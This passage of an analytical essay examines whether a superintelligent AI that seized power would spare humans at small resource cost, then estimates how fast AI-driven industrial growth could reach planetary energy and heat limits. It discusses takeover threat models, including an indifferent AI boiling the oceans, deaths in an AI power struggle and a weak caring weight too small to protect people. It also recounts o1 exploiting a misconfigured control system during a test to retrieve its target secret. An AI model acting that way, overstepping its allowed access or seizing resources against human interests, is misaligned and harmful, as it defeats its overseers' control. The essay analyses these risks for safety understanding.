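| Energy equal to present world use | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.17 milliseconds |
| Energy that 8 billion human bodies use | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.007 milliseconds |

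The last row assumes 100 watts per person and leaves out the losses in growing food, which are large.

An AI that spared people may lose more from delay than from forgone sunlight. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that an AI building factories as fast as possible could boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. To keep people alive, it might have to slow down, probably by less than a month. By Ord's estimate, a year's delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of reach. For an AI that planned to settle those galaxies, even a one-second delay would be a greater loss than the Earth's sunlight, which is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight in the affectable universe.

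Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive only as uploads, which are scans of their brains running on computers, might take a trillionth. An AI that kept people alive using as few resources as possible might therefore move them into shelters or computers and let the oceans boil.

### Why a small cost may not protect anyone

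The best-known reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion. One part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. Arnault could give any stranger $77 without noticing, but he doesn't, because he has no wish to. Similarly, an AI that left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would have slightly less for everything else it wanted, which would give it a reason to close the gap. It would have a reason to leave the gap open only if it cared about something on Earth that needed the light.

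Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes supports this reasoning. If the AI's goal gives no weight to life on Earth, the AI has reason to sacrifice that life whenever keeping it would divert even a small amount of resources from the goal. People would lose just as much if the AI took the sunlight, even though abundance would make the AI's gain smaller.

Several readers objected to the comparison because Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point, since Arnault chooses causes he cares about, and even if he gave away $77 at random, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts. One reader thought Arnault would gladly pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another replied that a superintelligence might face similar requests from many other beings, including its own earlier versions. A billion requests, each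 for as much sunlight as Earth receives, would take 45% of the Sun's output.

People might hope to pay for their sunlight by working for the AI. According to the standard economic argument of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia has to work 26 hours without trade and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45.

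This shows that trading is better for both than working alone, but Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. A superintelligence would gain by leaving people their sunlight only if people could make more of what it wanted than it could make itself with the same light. Horses lost most of their jobs when cars arrived, even though they worked for hay.

To explain why an AI would want all the sunlight, Yudkowsky says that companies keep building AI systems that persist with hard problems, because those are the profitable ones. In 2024, OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into a piece of software, but the software failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the software and made that copy print the secret o1 had been told to find. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence at a task,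 but weaker evidence that an AI would have goals that always benefit from more energy, since o1 stopped once it had the secret.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could spare people if it cared about them "by a very tiny fraction". The two sides therefore agree that sparing people would take few of a powerful AI's resources, but disagree about whether it would give human survival any weight at all.

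Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent AI would kill people as a side effect of using the Sun and the Earth for its own purposes. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that this could happen but thinks complete indifference is unlikely. He estimates that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, so an AI that people had built and worked with could easily end up caring slightly about them.

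Soares replies that getting an AI to care even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something resembling people, but it might then replace them with a version that suited it better, much as people who set out to preserve the wilderness might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered. This is the most serious difficulty for Christiano's argument, because a small weight on "something like humans" is another proxy, and an optimiser could satisfy it while sacrificing the people themselves.

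Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence. Humans are the only example of minds that could destroy many weaker ones, and their record supports both positions. They pay for nature reserves, but they have also driven many species to extinction without any hostility toward them.

Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that AIs that had seized power would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motivation would not be enough. It might fail if the AIs were impatient, raced one another for resources, or never got round to such a minor goal. A commenter on the post gives only a 10 to 15% chance that they would care at all.

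Even if small motivations protected people from industrial growth, they might still be killed in the seizure of power. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction, and attributes many of the deaths to the struggle for control. Christiano also considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die. A competitor that delayed by a few days could lose most of its share, even though the delay would make almost no difference to society as a whole. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks people would fight back rather than die passively as factories spread around them, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

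### How much a small weight protects

Abundance helps much more under some goals than others, even among goals that give people the same small weight. Suppose that an AI has a budget B and splits it between its main goal, which gets x, and people, who get y. Its objective could take three forms:

| What the AI maximises | What people get |
|---|---|
| x | Nothing, however large B is |
| ln x + w ln y | The share w / (1 + w) of B |
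| x + w ln y | The fixed amount w, however large B is |

Here w is the weight on people, and the third result assumes that B is larger than w. In the second case, extra resources help the main goal less and less, so people receive a constant share of a growing budget. With w at a billionth and B equal to the Sun's output, they would get about twice the light that now reaches the Earth. In the third case, the main goal gains as much from the last unit of energy as from the first. The AI gives people energy only until another unit would do more for its main goal, so they get the same amount whether its budget is one star or a galaxy.

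Christiano's comparison with human generosity fits the second case, because people usually value an extra dollar less as they get richer. An AI's main goal might not work that way. If it doesn't, growth gives people no extra protection, and what they keep depends entirely on the size of the weight.

The commenter who doubts that AIs would care also describes a caring one, which might lose one point for each person it killed and gain 1,000 points for each star it used. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, far more than it could gain from the whole solar system, so the commenter expects it to slow its expansion to spare them. But the affectable universe has about 10²² stars, and a year's delay would lose the AI roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ points, so it would wait no more than about two minutes to save the whole human race. This AI cares about people and would certainly leave them their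 sunlight, but it would still kill them if it couldn't find a nearly instant way to save them.

### Protection without caring

People could also be safe from an indifferent AI if something prevented it from taking what they need. In the formal model, a rule that reserves the Earth's sunlight removes every state in which the Earth loses that sunlight from the feasible set. The AI can then maximise its proxy over the remaining states, giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

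The rule is easier to enforce because obeying it would take so little from an AI. An AI that weighed gains and losses in proportion would obey if breaking the rule carried more than a one in 2.2 billion chance of losing everything it had. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay makes the related argument that killing people has its own disadvantages for an AI, since they would resist and other AIs might stop trusting it.

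Yudkowsky assumes that no one could impose even this small risk, because a superintelligence could develop weapons that killed everyone before they noticed. Soares adds that leaving people free would put the AI at risk, because they might build a rival. Christiano thinks that a moderately advanced civilisation could prevent them from doing so with much less than a trillionth of its resources. A rule therefore protects people only while someone can enforce it, or while other powerful AIs want it kept.

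Another approach is to give AI systems goals with diminishing returns. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making them risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on a much larger one. An AI that values energy in proportion to its amount would value a 1% chance of the Sun's whole output 22 million times as much as all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. People could not afford a payment large enough to make it give up that gamble. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept a small payment that people could afford to keep making.

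*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar suggestion for AI systems that cannot yet overpower their developers. If a system wants high scores so much that it does careless work to get them, its developers could satisfy that desire, which might free it to concentrate on being useful. The post treats this as a fallback and recommends first trying to avoid giving AI systems unintended desires.

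Yudkowsky doubts that modest goals would stay modest. An AI that is content with "good enough" might build a successor that isn't, because doing so would also be good enough. An AI with many separate desires would want all of the Sun's output if even one of them always benefited from a little more energy. Even an AI that wanted a single finished bridge could use more and more energy to check that the bridge was safe. All of an AI's goals therefore have to have diminishing returns, and the AI has to keep them that way when it changes itself or builds other systems.

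### Values for which no ceiling is high enough

The case for abundance has so far depended on human wants being fully satisfiable. Some people hold values that can never be fully satisfied, and for them a protected Earth might still be a disaster.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the future's potential value people would achieve if things went fairly well. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best future people could realistically achieve and a 50% chance of extinction.

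Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion people live free and happy lives in the solar system, nature flourishes and war has ended. Someone with satiable values might give this future 0.8 or more. But on what they call linear views, value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

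On linear views, having more resources does not make the trade-off less important. If an optimiser spends half of all resources on a worthless goal, half of the possible value is lost, whether the total is one star or 10²² stars. Leaving people the Earth's sunlight would preserve almost none of the possible value. The resources people keep also have to go to almost exactly the right use, because the best uses may be far more valuable than ordinary good ones.

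Linear views rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This strange consequence is one reason to think value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with such a limit are demanding too. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still roughly proportional to the resources it uses.

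If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, much depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose that one good star system gets halfway to the upper limit on good, and one equally bad system gets halfway to the limit on bad. If good and bad count separately, a single bad system would deprive a civilisation spread over 10²² stars of half its possible value. An optimiser could not then make up for the harm it did in one place by being generous everywhere else.

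Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow group of views that are easy to satisfy. On these views, there is a low limit on the value humanity can add, and it applies after bad is subtracted from good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems, because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad across many galaxies could turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one. They leave aside views on which some futures cannot be compared. Their argument also concerns the best future people could achieve, a much higher standard than everyone having enough food, warmth and freedom. Someone who asks only for the lower standard can accept the whole argument and still think that abundance would be enough.

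A demanding standard may still be achievable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The same could be true of very good futures if those who control the resources aim for them. An optimiser would not be aiming for them if its goal left out what makes them good.

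## How soon AI-driven growth could reach the ceilings

If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would reach the Earth's sunlight and heat limits in about four centuries. Doubling the growth rate would halve that time. Researchers have estimated how far AI could raise the growth rate in two ways. Some extend the recent growth in AI's electricity use. Others work out how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. The second method gives much shorter times to the limits, but those times start only once machines can do all the work.

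### If all energy use grew like data centres

Nachtrieb and Smith write the time to a limit as k / r, where k is the logarithm and r is the growth rate, and calculate k for five limits. For r, they use the growth rate of AI's electricity demand, measured by the capacity of the world's data centres. That capacity has grown by 12.7% a year since 2015 and by 15% a year over the last five years.

| Limit | k at 15% growth | Years if all energy use grows by 15% | Years if only data centres grow by 15% |
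|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 60 | 100 |
| Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water | 10.0 | 67 | 107 |
| All the deuterium in the sea | 22.0 | 147 | 187 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 204 | 244 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 35.5 | 237 | 276 |

They find that waste heat would boil the Earth in 67 years. Warming would reach Balbi and Lingam's threshold of 6 degrees after 42 years.

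These dates assume that the world's total energy use grows as fast as that of data centres, which use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The world generates roughly 110 EJ of electricity a year, so data centres use about 1.6 EJ, out of a total energy use of 633 EJ. At 15% growth a year, they would take about 40 years to reach today's total. The last column of the table adds those 40 years, so the boiling point is reached in about 107 years instead of 67. Growth of 2% a year in all other energy use would hardly change this, because AI would be using far more than everything else by then.

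The starting temperature also needs correcting, though it matters less. A coefficient k of 10.0 corresponds to warming the Earth from 255 kelvins, which leaves out the greenhouse effect. The real average is about 288 kelvins, so the surface would have to warm by 85 degrees instead of 118. Using 288 in the same formula lowers k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years, or about 102 years if growth starts from the data centres' share.

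Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a computer simulation in which AI's demand grows by 15% a year and other demand by 2%, which avoids the problem with the starting point. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and deuterium runs out in 2200. But the simulation leaves out waste heat, which at those growth rates would boil the oceans around 2130.

Five years of data are a weak basis for projecting a century of growth. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's energy demand, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space the obvious next step if growth continues. That gives readers some reason to check the arithmetic, which mostly holds up apart from the two starting values.

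For the world's energy use to grow by 15% a year, mines, factories and power stations would have to multiply as fast as data centres have. At present they can't, because each new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured the way machines can.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that robots could remove this obstacle. An industrial explosion is very fast physical growth that begins once AI and robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come in three stages.

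AI-driven growth would begin with AI directing human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make manual workers about twice as productive and the firms they work in about three times as productive. The manual workforce might also double if office workers who lost their jobs to AI joined it. Together these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold, but this would be a one-time gain because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

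Robots would then take over physical work. Once robot factories can make everything they need, including more robots, growth compounds. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four. Alternatively, a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and worked day and night might earn $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly would lengthen this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour would shorten it to about one.

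The last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger structures. Small things are quicker to make than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar base their speed limit on biology, where rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

Growth would speed up on the way to the ceilings because robots become cheaper as factories gain experience. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

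Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them, or more than 12,000 for every person alive. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, which leaves room for about 30 doublings. At one doubling a year, robots would reach the limit in 30 years. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, they would reach it in about six years. Davidson and Hadshar, who call their work a rough research note, expect growth to slow near the limit and warn that one slowly improving type of equipment could hold back all the rest.

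The limit of 100 trillion robots is probably too high. Running that many would take 10,000 terawatts, far more than the 6,000 to 7,000 that solar panels on all the world's land could supply. This excludes the energy needed to build the robots and run their factories. If the energy came from fuel, it would warm the planet by almost 6 degrees.

### The fastest an economy can copy itself

In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in more detail how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods.

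The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with one product. Suppose that making a dollar's worth of it each year uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of machinery, and that the machinery costs 80 cents in total. This leaves 40 cents to invest. Every 80 cents invested adds another dollar of yearly output, so output can grow by 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5 per year. In symbols,

g = (1 − a − d) / b

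where a is the materials used per dollar of output, d is the wear and b is the capital required. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 17 months.

A real economy has many products that depend on one another. Making steel takes electricity and machinery, and making machinery takes steel. Government statisticians record these links in input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. The numbers a, d and b become the tables A, D and B, output becomes a list x with one entry for each industry, and the equation becomes

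(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of positive numbers, implies that there is one mix of industries that can grow in step at the highest possible rate. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

Binder starts with free labour and then adds obstacles one at a time. Each row below includes the ones above it. The figures assume that plants run around the clock, as they might in wartime, with downtime for maintenance.

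| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

At today's working hours, the last figure would be 0.23, a doubling time of three years.

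Robots and computers add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot body that worked almost nonstop in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time, before accounting for the other obstacles, would rise only from 11 months to 18 months.

An economy that grew this fast would mostly make goods used to produce other goods. Machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries and got similar growth rates, so the result is not peculiar to American industry. The calculation assumes full automation. Binder presents slow-growth forecasts as, in effect, predictions that full automation won't happen, and grants that they may be right.

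### Ores, energy and delays

Fast growth would use up the richest ores first. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of metal, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. This lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

Energy is a bigger obstacle. Building the capital for an economy four times as large as today's would use most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, the growth rate before any delays would be about 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 for today's mix of fuels. Four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is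 optimistic.

The 14-month doubling time in the table therefore assumes cheaper energy than a fully clean grid could provide at present costs. Binder (2026) accepts this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He still gives roughly a year as the main result, but says an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

Construction takes time as well, and a delay costs more when growth is fast. If capital could grow at a rate g₀ without delays, but each new factory takes a time τ to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies

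g = g₀ × e^(−gτ)

because the factories opening today come from the smaller economy that existed τ years ago. With g₀ at 0.8, a delay of six months lowers growth to 0.59, and a delay of two years lowers it to 0.38. Most factories take one or two years to build at present, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. Because builders commit materials gradually, the average delay would be about half the construction time.

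People would also want to consume some of the output. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services people consumed. It is hard to predict how much they would reinvest, but Binder expects competition to push the share up. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

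### From today's economy to a self-copying one

All these rates are for an economy already arranged for growth. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and it could not switch at once because the machines that make machines are in short supply. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates, industry by industry, how fast the transition could happen without people's consumption falling below its present level.

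Machinery and metals could double in months. Electricity and other utilities would take longest, because power stations need a lot of capital and already make up a large part of the economy. With half of output going to investment and an average construction delay of six months, utilities would take 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again. Their output could not double in less than two years even if the economy reinvested everything it could spare.

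Low investment would delay the transition less than one might expect. In a simplified model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, the economy doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

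Production methods would also change once machines did the work. Companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive, and Binder estimates that adapting existing methods to cheap labour would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Factories would no longer need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner, because a 30-year lifespan is of little use in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used far more workers than a modern one but less capital for each tonne of steel. These gains are much less certain than the basic estimate. Binder is most confident about the savings on offices and other things only human workers need.

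A reader with an engineering background estimated a doubling time of about five weeks by imagining everything five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a small scale. The small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones to be of much use to people, and the reader did not work out how long that would take.

### How quickly solar panels could pay for themselves

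Better technology could speed up growth further, but any economy would need energy to build its power supply. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. A system that put all its energy into copying itself could grow at a rate of at most 1 divided by this time. For silicon panels at today's solar farms, the payback time is about a year.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for more studies of what advanced AI could physically build. The only public example Epoch knows of is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system. Its panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Machines would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. It would last one year, which is enough if the whole system is many times larger by then. Building the system, including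 iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about 0.9 million joules for each watt it supplied. A watt is one joule per second, so the system would take about 0.9 million seconds, or 10.4 days, to supply as much energy as was used to build it.

The factories that make the panels take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are young, so each has made few panels over which to spread its own cost. The payback time therefore rises with the growth rate:

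payback time = P + gQ

where P is 10.4 days and Q, which Binder estimates from the plants the system needs, is 154 days squared. Setting g equal to 1 divided by the payback time gives

Qg² + Pg = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, which doubles output every 13 days. Delays in production and in building the factories raise the doubling time to 16 days, and slow transport could raise it further. Across all the designs Binder considers, the shortest possible doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

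This is a lower bound on the doubling time, and the real economy could take much longer to double. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder expects they might hold growth back more. Parts of the design also need technology that no one has yet proved at scale. For instance, one catalyst in the batteries has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to work for a year. Still, the calculation makes it hard to argue that energy alone would keep doubling times above a year.

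### When growth would reach the ceilings

Binder calculates that his panels could supply 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land. That is 333 times the starting level of 18 terawatts, or about 8.4 doublings. Reaching the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings from the same level.

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Years to panels on all land | Years to the Sun's whole output |
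|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use grows by 2.3% a year | 30 years | 250 | 1,300 |
| Energy use grows by 15% a year | 4.6 years | 39 | 200 |
| Full automation, moderate saving | 2.2 years | 18 | 95 |
| Full automation, everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 10 | 50 |
| Production methods adapted to robots | 6 months | 4 | 22 |
| Limit set by energy payback | 10 to 30 days | 3 to 8 months | – |

The last two columns assume that growth keeps the same pace. The slow start would add two or three years to the rows for full automation. Using only clean energy at present costs would add more time, at least until the technology improved. Known reserves of the iodine and caesium needed for the panels would run out at about 100 terawatts, although iodine could come from seawater and other designs might do without caesium. The dates for reaching the Sun's output are the most speculative, because growth would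 have to continue in space at the same rate. However, they are of the same order as Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate that machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years.

Heat would probably become a problem before panels covered all the land. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels on all the land would warm the Earth by about 8 degrees, and would pass the 6-degree threshold at roughly 70% coverage. This overestimates the warming, because clouds reflect some of the light before it reaches the ground. In any case, half of the land would still be free of panels one doubling before full coverage, which is one or two years at Binder's rates.

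Full automation thus shortens the time to reach the planetary ceilings from centuries to decades or less. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly regard endless exponential growth as physically impossible, but think AI might produce something like it until land, energy or another limit stops it.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who argue that AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year, consider the ultimate physical limits too distant to prevent this within the century. This doesn't conflict with the dates above. If energy use grew as fast as output, at 30% a year, it would rise from 18 terawatts to 6,000 in about 22 years. Physical limits would therefore allow a period of explosive growth, though perhaps a short one. Erdil and Besiroglu also think that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, and count bottlenecks in physical production among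 the open questions.

### Diminishing returns

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that 30% a year could last. One of his objections concerns the model behind many forecasts, in which output Y depends on capital K:

Y = A × K^α

Here A stands for technology and K for capital, which includes machines of every kind once AI can replace workers. If α is exactly 1, doubling K doubles output and growth can continue at the same rate. If α is even slightly below 1, each new machine adds less than the last and growth gradually slows. Hammond thinks it unwise to base a forecast on α being exactly 1.

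Erdil and Besiroglu answer that α could be as low as 0.68 if more research made up for the diminishing returns. Hammond doubts that more research would do this, citing a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of US research halves every 13 years. He expects the returns to research to keep falling unless there is a major technological breakthrough.

Hammond's objection is strong against the claim that growth can last forever, but weaker against the claim that it can last long enough to reach a planetary ceiling. Suppose capital starts out growing at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, a tenth of it wears out each year, and α is 0.9. Output would then take about 17 years to increase 333-fold, instead of the 10 it would take if α were 1. If α were 0.7, growth would stop before it got that far, because replacing worn-out machines would eventually take all the investment.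 So α does not have to be exactly 1 for growth to reach the ceiling, but it must be fairly close.

Binder's calculation assumes that a second set of factories, supplied in the same way, makes as much as the first. It allows for poorer ores separately and has no single number like α. The factory assumption is reasonable for steelworks and solar panels while there is land to put them on. It is much less informative about GDP, which Hammond mostly discusses and which also depends on inventions and on what people want to buy. Binder does not try to convert physical output into GDP, because an industrial explosion would transform the prices used to measure it.

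### Tasks that machines cannot do

The economists Jones and Tonetti also expect automation to speed up growth, but "remarkably" slowly. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so output depends heavily on the ones that improve least. If a person must inspect each product, a factory with perfect robots can produce finished goods only as fast as that person works. Even if most tasks were automated, the few left to people would still hold back output.

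Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in every 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He adds that only industrial tasks matter here, because an economy of mines and factories could keep growing even if no robot could look after a child. But a 20-fold increase is about 4.3 doublings, half the number needed to cover the land with solar panels. For the economy to reach that ceiling, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks along the way, as Binder expects.

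Some of these bottlenecks may involve machines rather than people. A reader of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips would be hard to produce fast enough, because their supply chain is very complex and involves long waits for equipment. This might slow growth after the fourth doubling even if it did not slow the first. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that it could make up for long waits by expanding chip production further. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that broad industry categories might hide a bottleneck. The small share is only partly reassuring, because an economy needs chips however little it spends on them.

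### Who would want the output

Hammond also asks who would buy everything. He argues that production has to match demand in the long run. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble the half-empty cities that developers have built in parts of China. One of Binder's readers made the same point by asking who would buy a car every other day.

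Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new goods that people would want once they were cheap. But a tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings. Demand for ordinary goods might sustain growth through the first few doublings, but something else would have to drive the next five needed to cover the land with solar panels.

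Military competition is the most obvious source of unlimited demand, since a country can always want more weapons than its rival. One reader imagined automated factories that kept spreading across a planet even though its native animals had no use for the products. This would require a person or an AI to want growth for its own sake. An AI with an incomplete proxy goal, such as maximising output, could have that motive, so an economy run by such an AI is more likely to reach the ceiling than one that stops growing when people have enough.

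People could also decide to stop growth earlier. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work makes an industrial explosion look possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder expects laws to slow growth but thinks a complete halt would be very hard to maintain, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and any country that allowed this would soon become far richer than the others. He also discusses why competition makes restraint unstable in a Forethought podcast interview. His argument is strongest against a ban by one country acting alone. A partial slowdown agreed on by several large countries would still be useful, because halving the growth rate doubles the time left before each ceiling.

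## Which limits bind first

People run into local shortages long before an economy uses up the Sun's output. A town whose only power line is at capacity has a fixed budget of electricity, even if energy is plentiful elsewhere. If a data centre outbids the town's bakery for that electricity, the bakery has to do without. How long such a trade-off lasts depends on whether growth can relax the limit that causes it.

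| Resource | How growth can add to it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New factories, after several years | Very little |
| Electricity | New power stations and lines, after several years | The heat it turns into |
| Metals | New mines, poorer ores and recycling, often after a decade or more | The amount in the Earth's crust |
| Land | Taller buildings and higher crop yields | The area of the Earth |
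| A habitable climate | Cleaner energy, perhaps sunshades | The heat a planet radiates at a given temperature |
| Human time | Machines that take over chores | The 24 hours in a day |

New supply relieves a shortage only if it arrives faster than demand grows. If demand grows at rate r and new supply takes τ years to build, demand will be e^(rτ) times as large by the time the supply arrives. Over a five-year wait, demand rises 16% at 3% annual growth and more than doubles at 15%. Fast growth can therefore prolong a shortage of something that is physically abundant.

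### Power, land, water and chips today

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) cites estimates that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and will use 325 to 580 by 2028. The increase equals the full output of 17 to 46 large nuclear reactors. According to Turyshev, the usual obstacle is the time it takes to connect to the grid, build transmission lines and obtain equipment, more than the energy available over a year. The strain is greatest where data centres cluster. In Ireland, they use 22% of the national grid's electricity, according to a source listed in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026).

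According to research summarised in *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026), this demand is likely to raise electricity costs and strain local grids. Utilities often recover the cost of new lines and power stations from all their customers, so households may pay for capacity that a data centre needs. Regulators can prevent some of this by charging data centres for their own connections. Companies can build more power stations and lines, so the shortage is temporary rather than a fixed budget, but a family might still have to heat fewer rooms for, say, five winters. Cooling systems and generators also run day and night, and their noise can disturb neighbours' sleep and raise their risk of heart disease.

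Land is harder to add. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists Apple's Radian solar farm in Texas, which has a peak output of 300 megawatts and covers 2,300 acres (931 hectares). If such a farm averages a quarter of its peak output over the year, it supplies about 8 watts per square metre. At that rate, meeting the highest 2028 forecast of US data centres' electricity demand would take about 8,200 square kilometres of solar farms, or 0.1% of the country. The United States has ample room for them, but people and wildlife next to a new solar farm would lose open country that is hard to replace.

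The same calculation for the whole world gives a much tighter limit. Supplying today's 20 terawatts from such farms would take about 1.7% of all land, or less once electric motors and heat pumps replaced engines and boilers, which use more energy. If energy use grew thirtyfold, the farms would cover half of all land and compete with crops, forests and towns. Growth of 2.3% a year would reach that point in roughly 150 years, and growth of 15% a year in 23. Using roofs, deserts and the sea would reduce this competition somewhat. Nuclear power needs far less land, though it produces more heat.

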